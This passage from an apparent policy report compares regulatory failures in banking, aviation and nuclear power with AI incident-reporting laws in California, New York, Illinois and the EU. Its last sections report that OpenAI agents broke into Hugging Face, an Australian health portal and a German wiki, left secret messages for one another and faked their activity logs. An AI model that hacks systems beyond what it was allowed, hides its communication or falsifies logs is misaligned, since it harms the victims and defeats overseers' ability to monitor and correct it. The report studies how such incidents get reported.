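| November 2021 | It had basic weaknesses in planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings, then still rated liquidity as satisfactory in 2022 |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
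| August 2022 | Management was less than satisfactory | Made the first downgrade since 2017 and planned an enforcement agreement |
| December 2022 | Liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| March 2023 | The bank failed | The agreement was still a draft |

SVB's case closely resembles WaMu's. Examiners recorded the weaknesses, but the ratings were slow to reflect them. SVB's parent repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and switched to less cautious assumptions. Supervisors also accepted the company's description of the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a Federal Reserve regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action.

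Late in 2021 the team responsible for the parent company considered rating its governance as deficient. The Federal Reserve found that the team decided it lacked the necessary support because another team had rated the company satisfactory a few months earlier. Staff also dropped a planned enforcement agreement on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the regional reserve banks that do the supervising, rated the San Francisco reserve bank's programmes "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

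### Two explanations for the delay

The 2023 inquiry put part of the blame on deregulation. After the 2018 law, the Board raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Staff said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no formal policy required this. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Across the Federal Reserve System, supervisory staff shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while banking sector assets grew by 37%.

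The inquiry estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB's parent would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to act on the shortfall. But no ordinary liquidity requirement covers the loss of most of a bank's deposits in two days, so the earlier rules could have helped mainly by forcing the bank to change course sooner. The inquiry also conceded that the company might have kept itself small enough to avoid those rules.

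In September 2026 the Federal Reserve announced the initial findings of a second inquiry, by the consultancy Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first as an internal effort with a short timetable and a limited scope. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling attributed the delay in acting partly to a culture in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who could decide. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had caused the delay.

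Both inquiries are open to suspicion of political bias. Michael Barr, who led the first, has criticised the recent loosening of supervision. His successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned the second and is directing that loosening. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's ties to Quarles, and American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot yet check the basis for its conclusion about the 2018 changes.

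The two accounts conflict less than the political debate suggests. Starling criticizes what supervisors did once the vulnerabilities were visible, in March 2022. By then SVB had grown for years under the lighter regime, and the team that took over in 2021 had inherited the bank's good ratings. Both accounts also describe staff who wanted more proof before acting, but they disagree about whether policymakers had taught staff to want it.

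A third view is that supervisors focused on the wrong risks. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared their work to management consulting and argued that tougher supervision or more rules would not help unless examiners concentrated on core financial risks. The open findings partly support this. Thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems and data, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. But the seven findings on liquidity and interest rates, the risks that destroyed the bank, were enough to act on. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not evolved with the bank's risk.

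The 2023 inquiry found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. The best evidence of industry influence is that SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold. Many other bankers wanted this change, so his lobbying alone proves little about why Congress made it. Becker also sat on the board of the San Francisco reserve bank, but its directors take no part in supervision.

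### Lighter supervision since 2025

In new principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and focus less on procedures and documentation. The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025) reports that Bowman was also cutting regulatory staff by about 30%, and that Barr thought the cuts would make supervisors slower to act. Bank trade groups welcomed the principles.

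According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*, examiners should now close a finding when a bank's internal auditors confirm that the bank has fixed the problem, provided supervisors rate the audit function satisfactory. This safeguard depends heavily on how current the rating is, since supervisors found serious weaknesses in SVB's internal audit only in 2022. Examiners also may not require banks to place assets at the Federal Reserve in advance, a step that speeds up emergency borrowing. SVB had not made adequate arrangements for such borrowing when it failed.

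The OCC and the FDIC went further with a joint rule of August 2026, due to take effect on 2 November. Examiners will be able to issue a formal finding only for a violation of law or for conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm (National Law Review, *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*, 2026). They can record lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which banks do not have to correct. This new category closely resembles the OTS's lowest grade of finding at WaMu. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) argues that the category has an advantage, because informal suggestions will be less likely to become requirements.

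Fewer findings may make the serious ones harder to ignore, which is a fair lesson from SVB. The higher standard of proof is more worrying. Starling concluded that staff felt safe only when they were certain, and now having to defend every finding as material gives examiners another reason to wait.

Other changes address the confusion over decisions. Examiners now write monthly reports in which they can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would organise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). These changes are too recent for any bank failure to have tested them.

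### Nuclear power: an independent regulator and the Hamaoka data

Japan made the most thorough institutional change. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The Diet placed it under the environment ministry, away from METI, and gave its five commissioners legal independence in their decisions. The prime minister appoints them with the Diet's consent. NISA's staff could move back to ministries that promote nuclear power, but a "no-return" rule in principle bars NRA staff from doing so.

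The NRA's July 2013 standards made precautions against severe accidents compulsory and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Every reactor needed the NRA's approval before it could restart, so a plant stayed shut while questions remained unanswered. Under NISA, TEPCO could keep running Fukushima Daiichi while it postponed the tsunami review.

The NRA used this power in November 2024, when it refused to let Japan Atomic Power restart Unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. It was the first refusal under the new standards. During the review, the NRA also found that the company had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples.

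It did not catch what Chubu Electric was doing at Hamaoka, a plant on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area at risk of very large earthquakes. Chubu had applied between 2014 and 2015 for the reviews it needed to restart two reactors, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might suffer. In 2019 it told the NRA that it would calculate 20 estimates under different conditions and choose one close to the average. In fact it had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

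This is hard to spot. Suppose the simulated shaking averages 1,000 units, and individual results typically differ from that by about 200. The average of 20 random results will usually fall between 910 and 1,090. A company with 1,000 results can divide them into 50 sets of 20 and submit the set with the lowest average, which will typically be about 900. With 30,000 results it could expect to reach about 850. Every result in the set would be genuine, and the set would look like an ordinary sample. To detect the selection, the reviewer would have to ask how many other sets the company had calculated, or rerun the simulations independently.

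Gulf News' *Japanese nuclear plant faces scrutiny over potentially underestimated earthquake risks* reports that the NRA approved Chubu's ground acceleration estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023. The NRA learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower in February 2025. The whistleblower used the public interest reporting system under the nuclear reactor regulation law, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026).

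The NRA demanded documents and an explanation from Chubu and began its own inquiry. In December Chubu told the NRA that an internal investigation had confirmed misconduct. The NRA suspended the restart review late that month, and the public learned of the affair in January 2026. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data" (Adnkronos, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*). The NRA then decided to inspect Chubu's headquarters, according to an article in an anti-nuclear group's newsletter (van Evert, 2026, *Japanese nuclear power company falsified earthquake data*).

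The NRA handled the tip better than the ministry had handled Kei Sugaoka's letter about TEPCO in 2000. It still took about ten months to get confirmation, which came from the accused company. The delay was tolerable because the reactors had been shut since 2011, but it would have been hard to defend at a running plant.

Hamaoka is poor evidence of capture. The NRA had accepted the company's account of its method but stopped the review after learning it was false. A lack of expertise doesn't quite explain the failure either, because a specialist could have understood every figure in the submission without knowing about the discarded results. The case also doesn't fit Laffont and Tirole's model, because the evidence was already misleading when it reached the agency.

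### Which changes lasted

The clearest change in behaviour came where the law made a firm wait for the regulator's approval. Japan Atomic Power lost its case because it could not prove the site was safe. The FAA had a similar advantage over Boeing once it controlled production, because every month of delay cost the company money. At SVB, by contrast, supervisors felt they had to prove the bank unsafe, and it stayed open while they collected evidence. The power to make a firm wait does not guarantee that the regulator will look in the right place, as the missing bolts and the Hamaoka data showed.

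Abolishing the OTS removed one weak agency, but regulators were still slow to act. The Federal Reserve does not depend on fees from the banks it examines, yet it was almost as slow with SVB as the OTS had been with WaMu. That weakens the theory that fees explained the OTS's behaviour, though a single case cannot settle it. At least by 2022, the Federal Reserve also had the stricter rules, extra staff and enforcement powers that reformers usually ask for, but nobody enforced the regulation that SVB broke.

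Legislators also loosened several of the reforms. Congress raised the Dodd-Frank threshold after eight years. Japan limits reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension. In 2023 its parliament moved this limit from the law that the NRA administers to one under METI, and operators can now exclude some of the time their reactors stood idle. One of the five NRA commissioners voted against the change. Industry gained from both decisions, but the governments had their own reasons, including economic growth in the United States and energy security in Japan.

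The FAA ran a trial and published its reason before returning certificates to Boeing. The trial was limited, but it gave critics something to check. Neither Congress nor the Diet made its relaxation depend on a comparable test.

The reporting duties have the weakest track record. Boeing's workers did not create the record that would have revealed the missing bolts, and Chubu submitted data that concealed how it had made its selection. In Japan, the important information came from someone who reported outside the company's official submission.

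## Which reporting systems in aviation and nuclear power did produce candid reports, and why?

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send thousands of reports a month to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs. They report hazards and mistakes, including many mistakes of their own, and no employer or regulator has to approve what they write.

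### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, United, warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) until 2018, said in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that United had also told the FAA, and that the agency "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

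The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975. According to Connell, it received no reports in six months. Pilots had reason to avoid it because the FAA could suspend their licences. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), they had also helped the FAA with an earlier study of near collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated their data or left it out. The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports. It proposed NASA, which had researchers working on human error and no power to punish anyone. ASRS, run by NASA, opened in April 1976.

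Suppose a pilot drifts below her assigned altitude and reports it on a form with a strip at the top for her name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it, with her name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the accident investigators. Otherwise, an analyst may phone her for details. NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt without keeping a copy, deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people involved, and destroys the original.

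The receipt is useful if the FAA hears about her mistake from someone else. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years, and she reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows she is unfit to fly. The FAA also may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to penalise her, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

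Originally, one report shielded everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver of penalties. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency had completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms to file whenever they came close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA about them within the time limit. Aviation groups feared that people would stop filing reports. As a compromise, the waiver was kept, but it now protects only the person who files.

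Reports kept coming in. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and it says it now usually receives more than 10,000. Some of the growth comes from online filing and bulk transfers from airlines' internal schemes, so the increase doesn't show that immunity is unimportant. But it suggests that pilots would report without blanket immunity as long as nobody could trace a report to them. Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with infractions, so many of the people filing had no penalty to escape.

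NASA's *ASRS*, an earlier paper making the case for confidential reporting, argued that company-run reporting schemes are weaker because fear of lawsuits can distort what people say and a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. It also conceded that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, so a rise in reports about a runway does not necessarily mean the runway has become more dangerous.

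ASRS cannot fix anything itself, but its analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts to airports, the FAA and others, roughly one for every 280 reports. In one case, pilots complained that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in California were blinding them, and the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors. But in 1979 Bond told Congress that the FAA's regional directors all thought ASRS had given them no significant new data. Eisenbraun records that aviation groups identified significant benefits, and the FAA had a motive to play down ASRS's value because it was trying to cut back the scheme.

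### An investigator outside the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, the department that also contains the FAA. Congress passed a law in 1974 that made the board fully independent, because an investigator often has to decide whether the department's own rules or officials contributed to an accident. So the board did not need the transportation secretary's approval to criticise the FAA over the 787's battery and the 737 MAX's missing bolts.

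The board can subpoena records and witnesses and take charge of wreckage, but it cannot fine a company, change a rule or ground an aircraft. When it sends the FAA a recommendation, the transportation secretary must answer in writing within 90 days but may reject it. The board's authority therefore depends on publicity and on the accuracy of its findings. It relies on the industry for expertise and lets manufacturers and airlines assign engineers to its investigations. Congress has barred the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives those companies less reason to contest its findings.

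### Inspectors who live near the plant, and operators who inspect one another

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Congress split it up in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Japan did not separate the two roles until 2012.

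The NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reports that a plant typically has two resident inspectors. They can walk into the control room and compare what they see with what the company has filed. One NRC employee told her, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The NRC has long limited how many years a resident may stay at one plant, for much of that time to seven, so that inspectors do not adopt the staff's view of the plant. Having inspectors on site is not enough by itself, since OTS examiners had offices inside WaMu.

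Nuclear companies also inspect one another. Within months of Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. It sends teams of experienced operators to evaluate every American plant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes its influence to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private peer review. In a closed session at an annual conference, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

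Trade bodies do not normally embarrass the members who fund them, but nuclear operators accept it from INPO because another company's accident can ruin them. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this idea and judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The blogger Jack Devanney gives more weight to liability and insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all reactor owners contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers, and he argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Liability probably explains INPO's survival better than its creation, because when INPO was founded in 1979 the law capped each contribution at $5 million a reactor. Fear that one more accident would end the industry was a stronger reason to act quickly.

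INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant managers will speak openly. If regulators, journalists or people suing the company could read them, a manager would have good reason to hide a problem from the visiting team. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992, when it let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes how the FAA used the same reasoning in October 2026 to exempt from public disclosure the information that companies share through a government-industry safety partnership.

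Confidentiality makes INPO hard to judge from outside. As evidence of its effect, Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010. But this measures reliability, and the NRC was also tightening its rules during those years. INPO's private criticism did not fix the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's senior management, and the chairman and president left the following year. Peer pressure seems to have had the most effect after the regulator had shown that it would act.

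### The hole at Davis-Besse

By 2001 the NRC knew that the metal tubes passing through the lids of some reactors could crack and leak. It wanted plants at high risk to shut down and inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked for more time. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency let it run until February 2002. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost through the steel lid, which was about six inches thick, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to contain the reactor's high-pressure water at that point.

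The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for the cost to the company. The agency's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found the decision poorly documented. Three engineers the auditors hired thought that the NRC's reasons for the delay "lacked credibility", CBS News reported. The agency objected in a letter to the auditors, NRC (2004), that their draft did not give a balanced picture.

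This looks like the leniency that critics saw at the OTS, although Congress had separated the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power 27 years earlier. The company asked for leniency, and officials who could have refused gave it most of what it wanted. Cost may explain why the NRC waited, but waiting seemed tolerable because nobody there knew about the hole. GAO found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about past inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million. INPO's teams had also visited Davis-Besse, but their visits had not led the company to the corrosion.

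### Fifteen thousand close calls

NTSB (2026) told Congress that an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to the approach path to one of the runways.

There were many warnings before the collision. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, on which an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The Daily Record's *Fatal midair collision in DC result of ‘multitude of errors’, NTSB says* (2026) adds that the FAA had not acted on a recommendation to move helicopter traffic away after a near miss in 2013.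 Local controllers and helicopter operators had also raised concerns, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

Gizmodo reports that the FAA reviewed close calls case by case, and that the NTSB found no evidence that the FAA had done the annual safety reviews of helicopter routes it was supposed to do. Case-by-case review makes it easy to miss risk that adds up across many events, because each file would show two aircraft that landed safely. If each of the 85 serious events had carried a 1-in-200 chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision over the period would have been about 35%.

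Capture by industry is a poor explanation here because the FAA runs air traffic control itself. It was checking its own routes, and no company had to persuade it to leave them alone. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford accepted that the problem "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it. After the accident the agency restricted helicopters around Washington and studied other busy airports. In March 2026 it stopped controllers there from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by eye. It could have done the same analysis for Washington before the crash.

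### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The White House has gained more control over the NRC, the regulator that backs INPO. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important regulations for White House review, and in June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. Another order, in May, told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that limits on the fees the NRC can recover will enforce the deadlines, so a slow review can cost it money. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the May order also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, a role Congress gave to another agency in 1974.

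The NRC also has fewer people to check what companies tell it. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The White House proposed a 24.2% cut to the budget of the NRC's inspector general, whose office had investigated the Davis-Besse delay. An internal document that Nilsen describes proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, though officials said that resident inspectors would not be affected. In October 2026 the NRC began letting reactor licence applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. The NRC says its own reviews will remain independent, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Reusing good data is sensible, but the NRC still needs staff who know enough to question it.

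Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, argues that regulators must act faster because demand for power is rising, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (quoted in Acharya, 2026, *Independence does not mean isolation*). A deadline need not make a review lenient, and companies had complained for years about slow licensing. In a letter to Nieh, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported an efficient framework but questioned whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect of 27 rulemakings on safety and independent oversight. It also asked for the formal objections that NRC staff had filed. No serious accident has yet tested the new arrangements.

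### Candour without an answer

| System | Who learns of the problem | Why they hear about it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA analysts | NASA cannot punish the reporter and keeps no record of the name | Send an alert |
| NTSB | Investigators outside the regulator | They can subpoena records and witnesses | Make a recommendation that the transportation secretary must answer |
| Resident inspectors | NRC staff at the plant | They can look for themselves | Report to an agency that can close the plant |
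| INPO | Experienced operators | Findings stay private, and members fear one another's accidents | Rank the plant in front of rival chief executives |

None of these systems depends entirely on a company's official submission. The recipients get information from individual workers, from their own observation or under legal compulsion. In the two voluntary systems, they also cannot use it to punish the person who provides it. A separate agency in each industry can still impose penalties, however, and ASRS does not protect a pilot who breaks the rules deliberately. Bond's complaint in 1979 was partly fair, because a scheme that excuses everybody lets careless people avoid penalties. The compromise kept the anonymity that reporters valued and gave the FAA back much of its power to enforce the rules.

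These arrangements encourage people to report problems, but they put little pressure on anyone to respond. Unlike NTSB recommendations, ASRS alerts carry no 90-day deadline for a response, and a deadline would help only if someone had also added up the individual cases. Near Washington, nobody at the FAA had to explain why 85 serious close calls did not justify moving the route. At Davis-Besse, the NRC could have ordered a shutdown, but it could also grant a delay without writing down a convincing reason. If the NRC had explained its decision publicly at the time, outside engineers could have challenged it while the reactor was still running.

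## What must AI developers report today, and how far do the authorities depend on them?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier AI developers report dangerous incidents to an authority. The laws in California and the EU are in force, and those in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Australia has announced a plan but no bill, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

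### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to National Law Review. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's law and adds independent audits. The Paypers report does not give the Illinois deadline or name the body that will receive the reports.

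| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | In force; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe | A "critical safety incident" | Similar to California | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property |
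| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | – | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives it | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | – | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Who writes the standard | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, guided by the code |
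| Who verifies | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | The new office, helped by a university centre; the attorney general can sue | Independent auditors | The AI Office, which can demand documents |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event. Three require harm: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

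Under this definition, nobody would have to tell the state that a thief had copied a model's weights unless someone got hurt. The law in the lift example was stricter because it required the company to report any brake fault that *could* injure someone.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an event qualifies. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer that has classified an event as something else can believe that the period never started. New York's rule leaves less room for this, because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened, even if it is still investigating.

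In California, the developer also writes the standard it must meet. Its safety framework has to explain how it sets danger thresholds, what precautions follow from them and how it responds to incidents. The law does not specify how dangerous a model may be, and a developer can raise its own thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Boeing's authorized representatives had less freedom, because they checked aircraft against rules that the FAA had written.

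SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or demand its records. The developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to use any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company liable for it. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so. The office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

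The act does give the state a source of information other than the company's official report. If an employee works on the risk of critical incidents, the developer may not punish them for warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries, the incident reports and the employees' warnings are exempt from the state's public records law.

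New York will have more capacity to check what developers report. The state has opened a registration portal for large developers and set up a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems and help review the frameworks. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Countrywide escaped its bank supervisor by changing its charter, but a developer can't escape New York's law by moving its headquarters, because the law covers models that operate even partly in the state.

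The EU duty covers general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The act defines a serious incident in general terms, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that definition does not cover these models' reporting duty. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. It gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

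### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

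California officials discussed the attack at a legislative hearing on 10 August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The office was plainly right on most of the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The part about deception is harder to dismiss. An investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The testing exemption covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. The office could still have decided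 that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it did not say so in its quoted statements. It also had no power under the act to demand the evidence it needed to decide this independently.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review the law requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature can change the definition of an incident at any time, but no official is required to recommend a change.

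A report on the Hugging Face attack would have given the state little new information. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, when the attack was already public. A report on the irregular activity that OpenAI acknowledged detecting in May could have been more useful. If that activity had been reportable, the office would have heard of it by 15 June, more than three weeks before the attack.

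It is still unclear what OpenAI did with the May warning. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation.

### What the EU learned

On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about "incidents bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion into its systems two weeks earlier, so the official presumably meant that OpenAI had told the Commission about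 its role in that intrusion before telling the public.

The EU therefore received information about an event that California did not require anyone to report. The Commission thought the information the companies had volunteered was insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx. Hardwareluxx adds that the Commission had not found a violation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the demand as an investigation and notes that lawyers dispute whether the act applies.

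The dispute arises because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters points to this exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, and the model was unreleased. A Commission representative disagreed, arguing that the act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) thinks in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the exemption applied, the EU learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to report it.

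Two other incidents show how much is still left to the developer. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, which the public learned from Reuters in September. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a spokesman would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it met the requirement to report "without undue delay". OpenAI filed no official report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it anyway. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

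OpenAI has similarly complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended AI behaviour, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. That is a fair description of the rules, but OpenAI did not need a standard to tell the German site's owners or the authorities what had happened.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department, and released the recommendations on 10 November 2026. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The article does not date the intrusion or the notification, so it does not show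 how long OpenAI took to notify the government.

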